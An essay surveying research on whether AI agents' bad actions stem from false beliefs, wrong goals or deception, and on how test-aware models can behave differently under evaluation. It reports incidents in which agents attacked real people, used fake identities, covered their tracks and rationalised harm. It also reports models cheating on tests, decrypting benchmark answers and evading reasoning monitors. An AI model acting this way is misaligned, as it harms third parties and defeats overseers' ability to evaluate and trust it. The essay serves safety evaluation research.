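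The vault predictor might well forecast that an owner who found the photograph would say "The diamond is gone!" The owner would have no reason to say this if "diamond" meant whatever appears on camera. The contrived dictionary therefore misrepresents what people mean, and the predictor contains the information needed to reject it. But the trainers can check answers only where the two dictionaries agree, so rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reporter will use the right dictionary.

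David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content could help build a "thought logger", a system that records an AI's relevant beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. Such a system would need an account of what makes one dictionary for translating a network's internal states correct, and a method for finding that dictionary inside the network.

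## Telling a mistaken belief from a wrong goal or a lie

Until a reliable thought logger exists, owners have to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from less direct evidence. Suppose the vault agent reports that the diamond is safe, and the owner then finds an empty pedestal. The agent may have trusted a frozen camera and reported what it believed. It may have learned in training to give answers that people accept, without caring what they believe afterwards. Or it may have strategically deceived the owner to keep them calm until the thief was far away.

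If the agent trusted a broken camera, a new camera would help. If it learned to please its evaluators, it needs different training. If it lied to protect the thief, the owner has to stop relying on its reports, including any report that it has reformed. Mistaking an honest error for a lie is also harmful, because retraining the agent doesn't fix the camera.

A false belief can also hide a bad goal. Suppose an agent values having the diamond at 10 and getting caught at −20, and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent leaves the diamond alone and its record looks perfect. If it learns that the real chance is 10%, stealing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the agent would steal. Better information would therefore make this agent's behavior worse, even though it would fix the agent with the frozen camera.

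### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues came to this problem because they wanted to test deception detectors. Such a test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough of these examples, and to explain why, they adapt a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson devised in 1986 for deception in animals.

In passive deception, an animal gives off a misleading signal that it cannot turn off. A stick insect, for example, looks like a twig whatever it is doing. A comparable machine is an image generator trained against a network that detects fakes. Training shapes all its pictures to fool that network, but the generator never decides to deceive anyone.

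Conditioned deception depends on circumstances, but instinct or habit is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines by the door, then plays in the garden when let out. Its owner wrongly believed it needed the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues put a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice in this group, since the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

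Tactical deception is an action taken because of its effect on another's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold, and would play differently if she expected him to call. Researchers have documented sophisticated social deception in primates and in birds of the crow family. A model that deliberately does badly on a test because it expects a low score to get it deployed would also be engaging in tactical deception.

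Only tactical deception counts as strategic deception. Developers can deal with simpler kinds by ordinary means, such as measuring how often a chatbot flatters its users and changing its training. But a model that deceives tactically might detect the measurement and behave well while it lasts. A detector that works on reflexive deception may also miss tactical deception, because the two need not share any mechanism inside the model.

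The dog's owner could find out which kind of deception it is engaged in by looking openly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. The equivalent test for an AI system is to vary what the model has reason to think about its audience.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose behaviour is hard to classify. It learned by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications, and another copy of it decided each case from the summary. The training data rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the biased decisions past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal information, or it could have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith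 and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

### Role-play

Most language models are hard to provoke into lying, so researchers often put them in fictional scenes. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own upright posture and steady gaze, then assured the President that everything was safe.

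MASK would count this answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, and the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction. If it was, an accurate detector of intent to deceive would find none.

Smith and colleagues tested how believable models find such scenes by asking several models whether they would expect to see each prompt in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts collected from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher. However, the questions themselves may have prompted these judgments, and a model that rates a scene implausible when asked may not have considered its plausibility while playing the part.

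The same doubt affects a well-known test in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The model receives an illegal tip, and if it trades on the tip, it has to explain the trade to its boss. If it lies, it deceives a character in the story, and it may assume that the real user knows this.

Some apparent lies may be clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer would help them build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, which on its own would look like well-meant deception, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plans. Someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would be unlikely to add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model was seeking a compromise between refusing and obeying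 the demand for one letter. They say it is also possible that the model was trying to deceive the user but wasn't capable of leaving out the disclaimer.

### When a prompt changes what the model believes

Many tests establish what a model believes in one conversation, assume that it believes the same in another, and count a contradiction as a lie. Smith and colleagues tried this with a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) that told Gemini it was Qwen, a language model from a different company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen.

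The model also kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts that came close to breaking its safeguards. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, inviting the model once to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

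Gemini does not seem to have been just obeying its instructions. If it had been, telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to pretend to be a less plausible character, should have had the same effect, but neither instruction did.

A researcher can normally find out what a model believes by asking the same question in several ways and checking that the answers agree. This does not work if the model may be lying, because a model keeping up a lie will also answer consistently. The researcher then has to infer the model's current belief from its behaviour in other contexts, where it may believe something else.

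Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Biologists can usually infer something about an animal's beliefs from its actions, because most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A chatbot also has few ways to reveal them, because it only produces text. If it contradicts itself, observers can't tell which statement it meant, whereas a person who says the safe is empty and then goes back for the jewels shows that they didn't believe what they said.

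### Five proposed ways around the problem

One proposal is to detect any statement a model makes while believing it is false, whatever its reasons. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them could help researchers question a suspect model. Researchers would still need to know what the model believed to distinguish lies from errors, and they would have to decide whether lines in a story count as false. The detector would also miss a model that misleads people by choosing which true things to tell them.

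Researchers can also use the chain of thought to label examples. When a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, there is little doubt. But this approach labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest, so it cannot show whether a detector would catch those cases. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for 2025 models, which needed to write out any complicated plan. They expected this to change as models learned to do more without writing, to write in code, or to reason without ordinary language.

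A third idea is to plant a belief through training and then teach the model to lie about it. The usual way to plant the belief is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that all treat some claim as true. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, and researchers can check whether it worked only with the same uncertain tests of belief as before. Teaching the model to lie makes checking harder, because a model that hides the belief well no longer shows the behaviour that would confirm it has the belief.

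Researchers who study models in realistic work can compare what the models do with what they say. But in real tasks, any suspicious act has more possible innocent explanations, and much of what looks like deception there may be habit learned in training.

The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked, and that a developer would want strong evidence before halting a deployment because a detector had flagged a lie.

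### Changing the belief to see whether the action follows

The most useful test is to change the agent's belief and see whether its action changes, since an action based on a belief should change when the belief does. In expected utility terms, the researcher changes the agent's probabilities (P), keeps its utilities (U) fixed, and observes its choice. An agent that attacks a computer because it believes the computer is a simulation should stop once it is convinced that the computer is real. If it continues after being convinced, that belief was not the reason for the attack.

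The test cannot identify every combination of beliefs and values, since the two umbrella buyers responded identically to the same forecast. It can still show whether a particular belief affects a particular action, but only if the researcher is sure that the belief changed and nothing else relevant did.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, deals with a case where something else usually does. They wanted to know whether a model was trying to please the grader, the system that scores its work in training. Suppose researchers convince a model that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) to ordinary loops, and the model starts writing comprehensions. It may be after a high score. But it may also have inferred that its users like comprehensions, and be writing them for the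 users' sake. The two explanations make different predictions only if the model also believes that the users want something else:

| What the model believes | A model that serves the grader writes | A model that serves its users writes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions, if it infers that users want them too |
| The grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops | Comprehensions | Loops |

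Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to instill such contrasting beliefs in versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Each version learned that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

This is good evidence that the training made the model more inclined to seek reward, because the rival explanation, that it was trying to help its users, predicts the opposite choice. But this conclusion depends on both beliefs taking hold about equally. If later versions had absorbed the documents about the grader more thoroughly than those about users, they would have sided with the grader more often without caring more about it. The researchers point out that the method would work with any other technique for changing beliefs.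 The method could also help measure other tendencies that models may hide when they suspect a test, since the beliefs come from training and not from the prompt.

Another method is to read the agent's beliefs without changing them. Arghal and colleagues decoded a model's map of a grid from its activations and found that more than half of the model's wrong moves would have been right on that map. The model's input showed the entire grid, so missing information could not explain its errors. If the decoded map accurately reflected the model's beliefs, the model had the correct information and still represented the grid wrongly.

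Their experiments with keys show where such a map would be useful. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

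Training may have left the model with an attraction to keys, which would be a small goal failure. Or the model may have believed there was a door somewhere, since its instructions included what keys and doors were for. Its moves would look the same either way. A door on the decoded map would favour the belief explanation, and the lack of one would favour the attraction to keys.

What an observer finds depends on when they read the activations, though. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations represented more of the grid and a longer plan than they did afterwards, when they mainly represented the next move. An observer who read them only at the moment of action could miss much of the information about the grid that the agent had used to choose that action.

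### What the agents of July 2026 believed

In the summer of 2026, several agents under test acted against real people and systems, and investigators had to answer these questions about those actions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic's Claude family, took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the agents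 had caused real-world harm.

When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. By adjusting to another person's suspicion, it passed a test that the whining dog fails. But it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it took them for characters in the exercise, its lies were tactical but still resembled those of the trading bot, which deceives a fictional boss. AISI said its early analysis of whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test gave "a mixed picture".

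Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing the evidence. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that presented real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, or stopped it and questioned it.

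Given about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed with an explicit order not to attack had far more effect than the clarifications, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

An agent that attacks despite apparently knowing the facts may have a wrong goal, but it may also have the right belief and values and never apply them to the decision. Its answers show what it would say when asked, and the question may have drawn its attention to something it was otherwise ignoring. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attack runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked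 in situations where they said, if asked, that a real person would be harmed, but only three showed a clear gap between answer and action when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if a human developer uses an assistant of this kind. In 21%, it cited the match between the project and the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes would have gone in both directions.

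Mythos 5 also became surer over the course of an attack, saying more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. A second model, which judged only the new evidence from each run, found that this evidence suggested a real maintainer in 18 of 25 runs, was neutral in six and supported Mythos 5's belief in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. If they are right, the usual way of separating belief failures from goal failures fails here, because it assumes that an agent's beliefs come from its evidence, and in this case the goal helped produce the belief. The agent might sincerely think that the maintainer is simulated, and correcting that belief would do little good because the agent would find another reason to hold it.

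The researchers are cautious about their findings because most of their evidence consists of what the models wrote, which they see no clear way to verify. Their reruns also took place in a simulation, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was correct in those runs. In 9% of the reruns, Mythos 5 considered whether the results it was seeing were simulated. This low rate suggests that the simulation did not distort its behaviour much. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

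### Similar attacks with different explanations

Anthropic had already changed its mind about a separate group of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by an outside company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, and this was false. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) withdraws that explanation, and concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's own statements. Three models that had done similar things turned out to differ when researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence:

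| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the target was real changed what it wrote but not what it did, unless they were unmistakable |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | It usually carried on attacking |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised this |

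Opus 4.7 comes closest to a belief failure. It found a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its instructions and assumed that this was its target. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, which builds security tests, describes how such a confusion can arise. It had picked a name that it thought belonged to nobody, but the name matched a real web domain. A better-chosen name would have prevented the attack, but Opus 4.7 would still have been careless, since it hardly ever questioned its assumption before it did serious damage.

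The case of Mythos 5 is harder. The model could recognise evidence that the system was real: separate copies, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it clearly drew that conclusion from only 1% of the results. In reruns starting just before it committed to the attack, adding evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the attack in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence.

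Adding one line stating that the system was live on the public internet reduced the original attack to 0%, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its belief about whether the target was real did affect its behavior once the evidence left no doubt. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that gave enough weight to harm would stop well before it was certain. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing the task and −*c* to harming real people, and thinks the target is real with probability *p*. It should go ahead only if *p* × *c* is less than 1. If it considered the harm 100 times as important as the task, it would stop as soon as *p* exceeded 1%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%. Even if that was its honest opinion, it was giving the harm less than 20 times the weight of the task.

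When asked why it was proceeding despite the 5%, the model lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Anthropic put similar questions to it at many points where it had admitted some risk of real harm. In 56% of these cases it switched to claiming that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Its answers contradicted each other, so they cannot all have been honest. It also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% of cases, compared with 13%) when told that no operator would read its reply. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and considers the effect of privacy small.

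Another explanation for the single line that worked is that the model responds to whatever it has read most recently. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. An agent with a stable belief that its target was off limits should not have needed reminding so soon.

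These results also bear on the proposal to label deception from the chain of thought. Mythos 5 wrote at length about its situation, and a reader who believed it would have recorded an honest mistake. Anthropic found that new monitoring systems that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as not real. Other monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour, so an operator can stop an attack without knowing what the attacker believes.

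A belief that the target was simulated is less likely to explain an incident that OpenAI disclosed in the same month. According to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability when they identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a probable source of information about the test. An agent that goes there for such information presumably expects to find the real site. The models may still have believed that the test allowed this, and investigators would need to vary that belief separately.

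### Agents that looked harmless

AISI's investigators also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered the chance of a similar attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never did. However, GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider, which Opus 5.5 never did, so a count of deliveries alone would make GPT-5.5 look as harmless as Opus 5.5.

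The two models also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have stopped short of delivery because it expected to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this might partly explain why OpenAI's more capable models did worse, with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

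Opus 5.5's score of zero also doesn't prove that it has better values. In the reruns of the original incident, it wrote more than earlier Claude models did about possibly being in an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally don't attack.

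## Testing an agent that may recognise the test

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The cause could be better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, and good results alone don't show which.

Similarly, a driving examiner sees only how a candidate drives with the examiner in the car, and has to infer how they will drive alone. If the candidate keeps to the speed limit only when watched, a second test will give the same result as the first.

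### Agents that agree on every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises the problem. Let E be the evaluation and Z something the agent can observe. The mutual information I(Z; E) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about E, and it is zero only if the two are independent. An agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some Z for which I(Z; E) > 0.

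An agent can be evaluation-aware under this definition without having any concept of a test. Suppose inspectors visit the vault only by day, and the agent guards the diamond well only when the lights are on. It may need light to see thieves, or it may be waiting for the inspectors to leave. Santos-Grueiro calls the first kind of dependence incidental and the second strategic, and the definition covers both. It also covers a lot of harmless behaviour. If test prompts tend to be longer than real ones, a model that answers long prompts more cautiously counts as evaluation-aware.

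Santos-Grueiro then defines an agent's indistinguishability set, which contains every possible agent that would produce the same test results with the same probabilities. Testing can verify what kind of agent it is only if no other kind is in the set. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the agent in a finite number of situations.
- Some possible agents can adjust their behaviour to signs of a test.
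- At least two possible agents behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that the test cannot tell these two agents apart. But the third assumption already contains this conclusion, since agents that do the same thing in every tested situation must get the same results. The second assumption adds nothing to the proof, because two agents could differ on an untested task for reasons unrelated to testing. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, acknowledges that it follows directly from the finite number of tests, and leaves open how likely training is to produce an agent that behaves well only when tested.

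A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the tests, but they are missing half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another agent's goal is to take as few steps as possible, and it follows the safe path only if it sees enough guardrails. In 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

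The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and deployment can diverge, which is more useful than the theorem. Let R record whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, with equal chances of each, and let Z now stand for everything the agent observes. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

√(2 · I(Z; R)).

Suppose tests and real tasks differ only in one cue, which appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real tasks. The mutual information is about 0.02 nats (using natural logarithms), so the limit is about 20 percentage points. An agent that misbehaves whenever the cue is missing nearly reaches this limit, because it misbehaves in 40% of tests and 60% of real tasks. Evaluators can therefore restrict how much an agent can hide by making tests hard to recognise.

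Strong guarantees need tests that imitate deployment almost perfectly, though. To be sure that misbehaviour is at most 0.1 percentage points more common in deployment, the evaluator would have to reduce the mutual information to 0.0000005. A long task also gives the agent many small cues, which together may reveal much more than any one of them.

### A small model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to show that such a model can behave like the second agent on the grid. The training taught it to output a label meaning "refuse" when a prompt's opening instructions indicated an evaluation, and one meaning "comply" when they indicated deployment. On new prompts with the same two sets of instructions, it always chose the right label. An evaluator who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen the model refuse every time.

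The model had not learned to recognise evaluations in general. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) and gave no valid label in about two-thirds of cases. It output "refuse" about as often for prompts meant to indicate an evaluation (458 of 1,440) as for those meant to indicate deployment (501 of 1,440).

One such model proves that ordinary fine-tuning can produce behaviour that depends on signs of a test. It is not evidence that training that doesn't aim for such behaviour would produce it, or that a model would use these signs to protect a hidden goal. The labels also only represent behaviour, since the model never did anything harmful. An evaluator who tried a few different wordings would have noticed that something was wrong.

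### What fifty clean tests are worth

The theorem requires two agents that match on every test, but an agent that fails to recognise some tests will sometimes reveal its goal failure. The strength of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on how often such an agent would reveal it.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is a concealer, which behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. Otherwise, the agent always behaves well. If a concealer recognises 90% of tests, its chance of passing any one of them is

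0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

If it recognises each test independently of the others, it passes 50 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. After 50 clean tests, the chance that the agent is a concealer is

0.05 × 0.077 / (0.05 × 0.077 + 0.95) ≈ 0.4%.

A concealer that recognises every test also passes every test, so the chance stays at 5% after 50 tests or 50,000. The table gives some cases in between:

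| Tests, all clean | Chance that a concealer passes them all | Chance that the agent is a concealer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tests, of which it recognises 90% independently | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 tests, of which it recognises 99% independently | 78% | 3.9% |
| 50 tests from one template, which it has a 90% chance of recognising | 90% | 4.5% |
| 10 tests from each of five templates, each with a 90% chance of recognition | 59% | 3.0% |
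| 5 tests, of which it recognises 10% independently | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Any number of tests, if it recognises them all | 100% | 5% |

Five tests that a concealer rarely recognises are slightly more likely to expose it than 50 that it usually recognises. If it recognised 99% of tests, the owner would need about 510 to reduce the chance of missing it to 0.4%. Independence between tests matters just as much. If all 50 tests share a template, an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, so the owner has in effect run a single test.

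### How often models notice

Recent figures for how often agents recognise tests are high, but they measure different things. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. We can also infer little from the 96% about how well the model can spot a test unless we know how often it has the same thought during real work. If the thought also occurs in 96% of real tasks, it carries no information about whether the model is being tested, but if it occurs in only 5% of them, it is a very good guide.

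Anthropic uses another measure in its system card for Mythos 5.2, the document describing its pre-release tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the measure works. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

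By this definition, the 43% should count only cases where awareness affected what the model did. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge who finds a link between a thought and a choice also cannot see what the model would have chosen without the thought.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour.

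A model's output can also differ from what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They calculated the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this difference separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

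The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations predicted this at least as well. But models in which the signal was artificially strengthened wrote about tests more often, so the signal can influence what a model writes.

It is doubtful that the signal amounts to a belief. Real conversations differ from benchmark questions in style and subject, and a model could represent those differences without concluding that it is being tested. Two of the models already had a weaker form of the signal before they were trained to be assistants.

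A model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about the MASK prompts, it often seemed to recognise them as tests. Models are also getting better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

### Changing the signs of a test

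To find out whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does, researchers have to vary the signs that it is a test while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. peralice added one line to the start of the prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. This cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

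The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one prompt change, in a single environment. That change had been the most revealing in peralice's earlier work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they cast doubt on Fable 5.2's good record on a wider set of such traps, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

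Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how agents on long tasks responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

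Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling them what the evaluation measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of its purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

These findings may be compatible with peralice's. The line that stopped Fable 5.2 from cheating both announced a test and disclosed that it measured behaviour. A model that knows it is being tested still has to guess what counts as success, and one that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may ignore a warning in order to finish the job.

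A lack of effect is also ambiguous. The model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance and which Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage, or it may have already recognised the test without the extra sentence. Fable 5.1's result is easier to interpret, because it cheated in more than half of the runs even after reading that the benchmark measured its behaviour.

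Another way to isolate the effect is to suppress the awareness inside the model. In an experiment from an Anthropic system card, quoted by Ivanov, researchers inhibited a direction in a Claude model's activations that distinguished testing from conversation. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Inhibiting random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. However, inhibiting other directions associated with evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects, and it is hard to know whether the direction that worked represents only testing.

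Even with the direction inhibited, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did normally. This suggests that awareness of being tested explained some of its good behaviour but not all of its improvement over Sonnet 4.5, unless the model could still recognise tests in some other way.

A model trained to behave better may also improve on tests partly because it recognises them more often. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. The share of runs in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement. If every additional run that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, greater awareness would explain 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage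 points. For the smaller model o4-mini, the same calculation gives 4.6 of 8.4 points. Awareness could explain more than this, because models don't always mention a test that they recognise.

Recognising a test can also worsen an agent's behaviour or inflate its score. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Mythos 5 justified its attack in AISI's exercise by claiming that the people it targeted were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model writes that nothing is real. This seems right, because an agent that behaves badly whenever it thinks the stakes are imaginary will sometimes do so by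 mistake when they are real.

### Making tests more informative

Behavioural tests are still needed. A single failed test can reveal a serious problem, whatever the agent believed, and Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests can find failures and measure how common they are under particular conditions. The grid experiment also shows that a small change can sometimes improve a test. The agent that depended on guardrails failed in about 48% of deployment runs, where half the bridges had none, so it must have failed in about 97% of the runs without them. Removing the guardrails from ten of the 1,000 test layouts would almost certainly have revealed this dependence.

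Cherep, Singh and Maes make a general case for this kind of testing in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026). They want researchers to study AI agents as biologists study animals, by observing them, disturbing their surroundings and interpreting what they do. Measuring only outcomes misses how an agent achieved them. Two negotiators may get a client the same discount, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats.

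In robotics, walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning score about as well on standard benchmarks as a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the trained controllers get much worse and the simple one keeps walking. The standard benchmarks don't show this difference because they don't disturb the sensors.

Cherep and colleagues also warn, based on research on animals, that failing to detect an ability does not prove that it is absent. Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to their approach too, since an experiment that disturbs an agent's surroundings is still a finite test that the agent might recognise. But in the table's terms, varied experiments replace 50 tests from one template with tests from many, and each new variation is another chance for a concealer to make a mistake.

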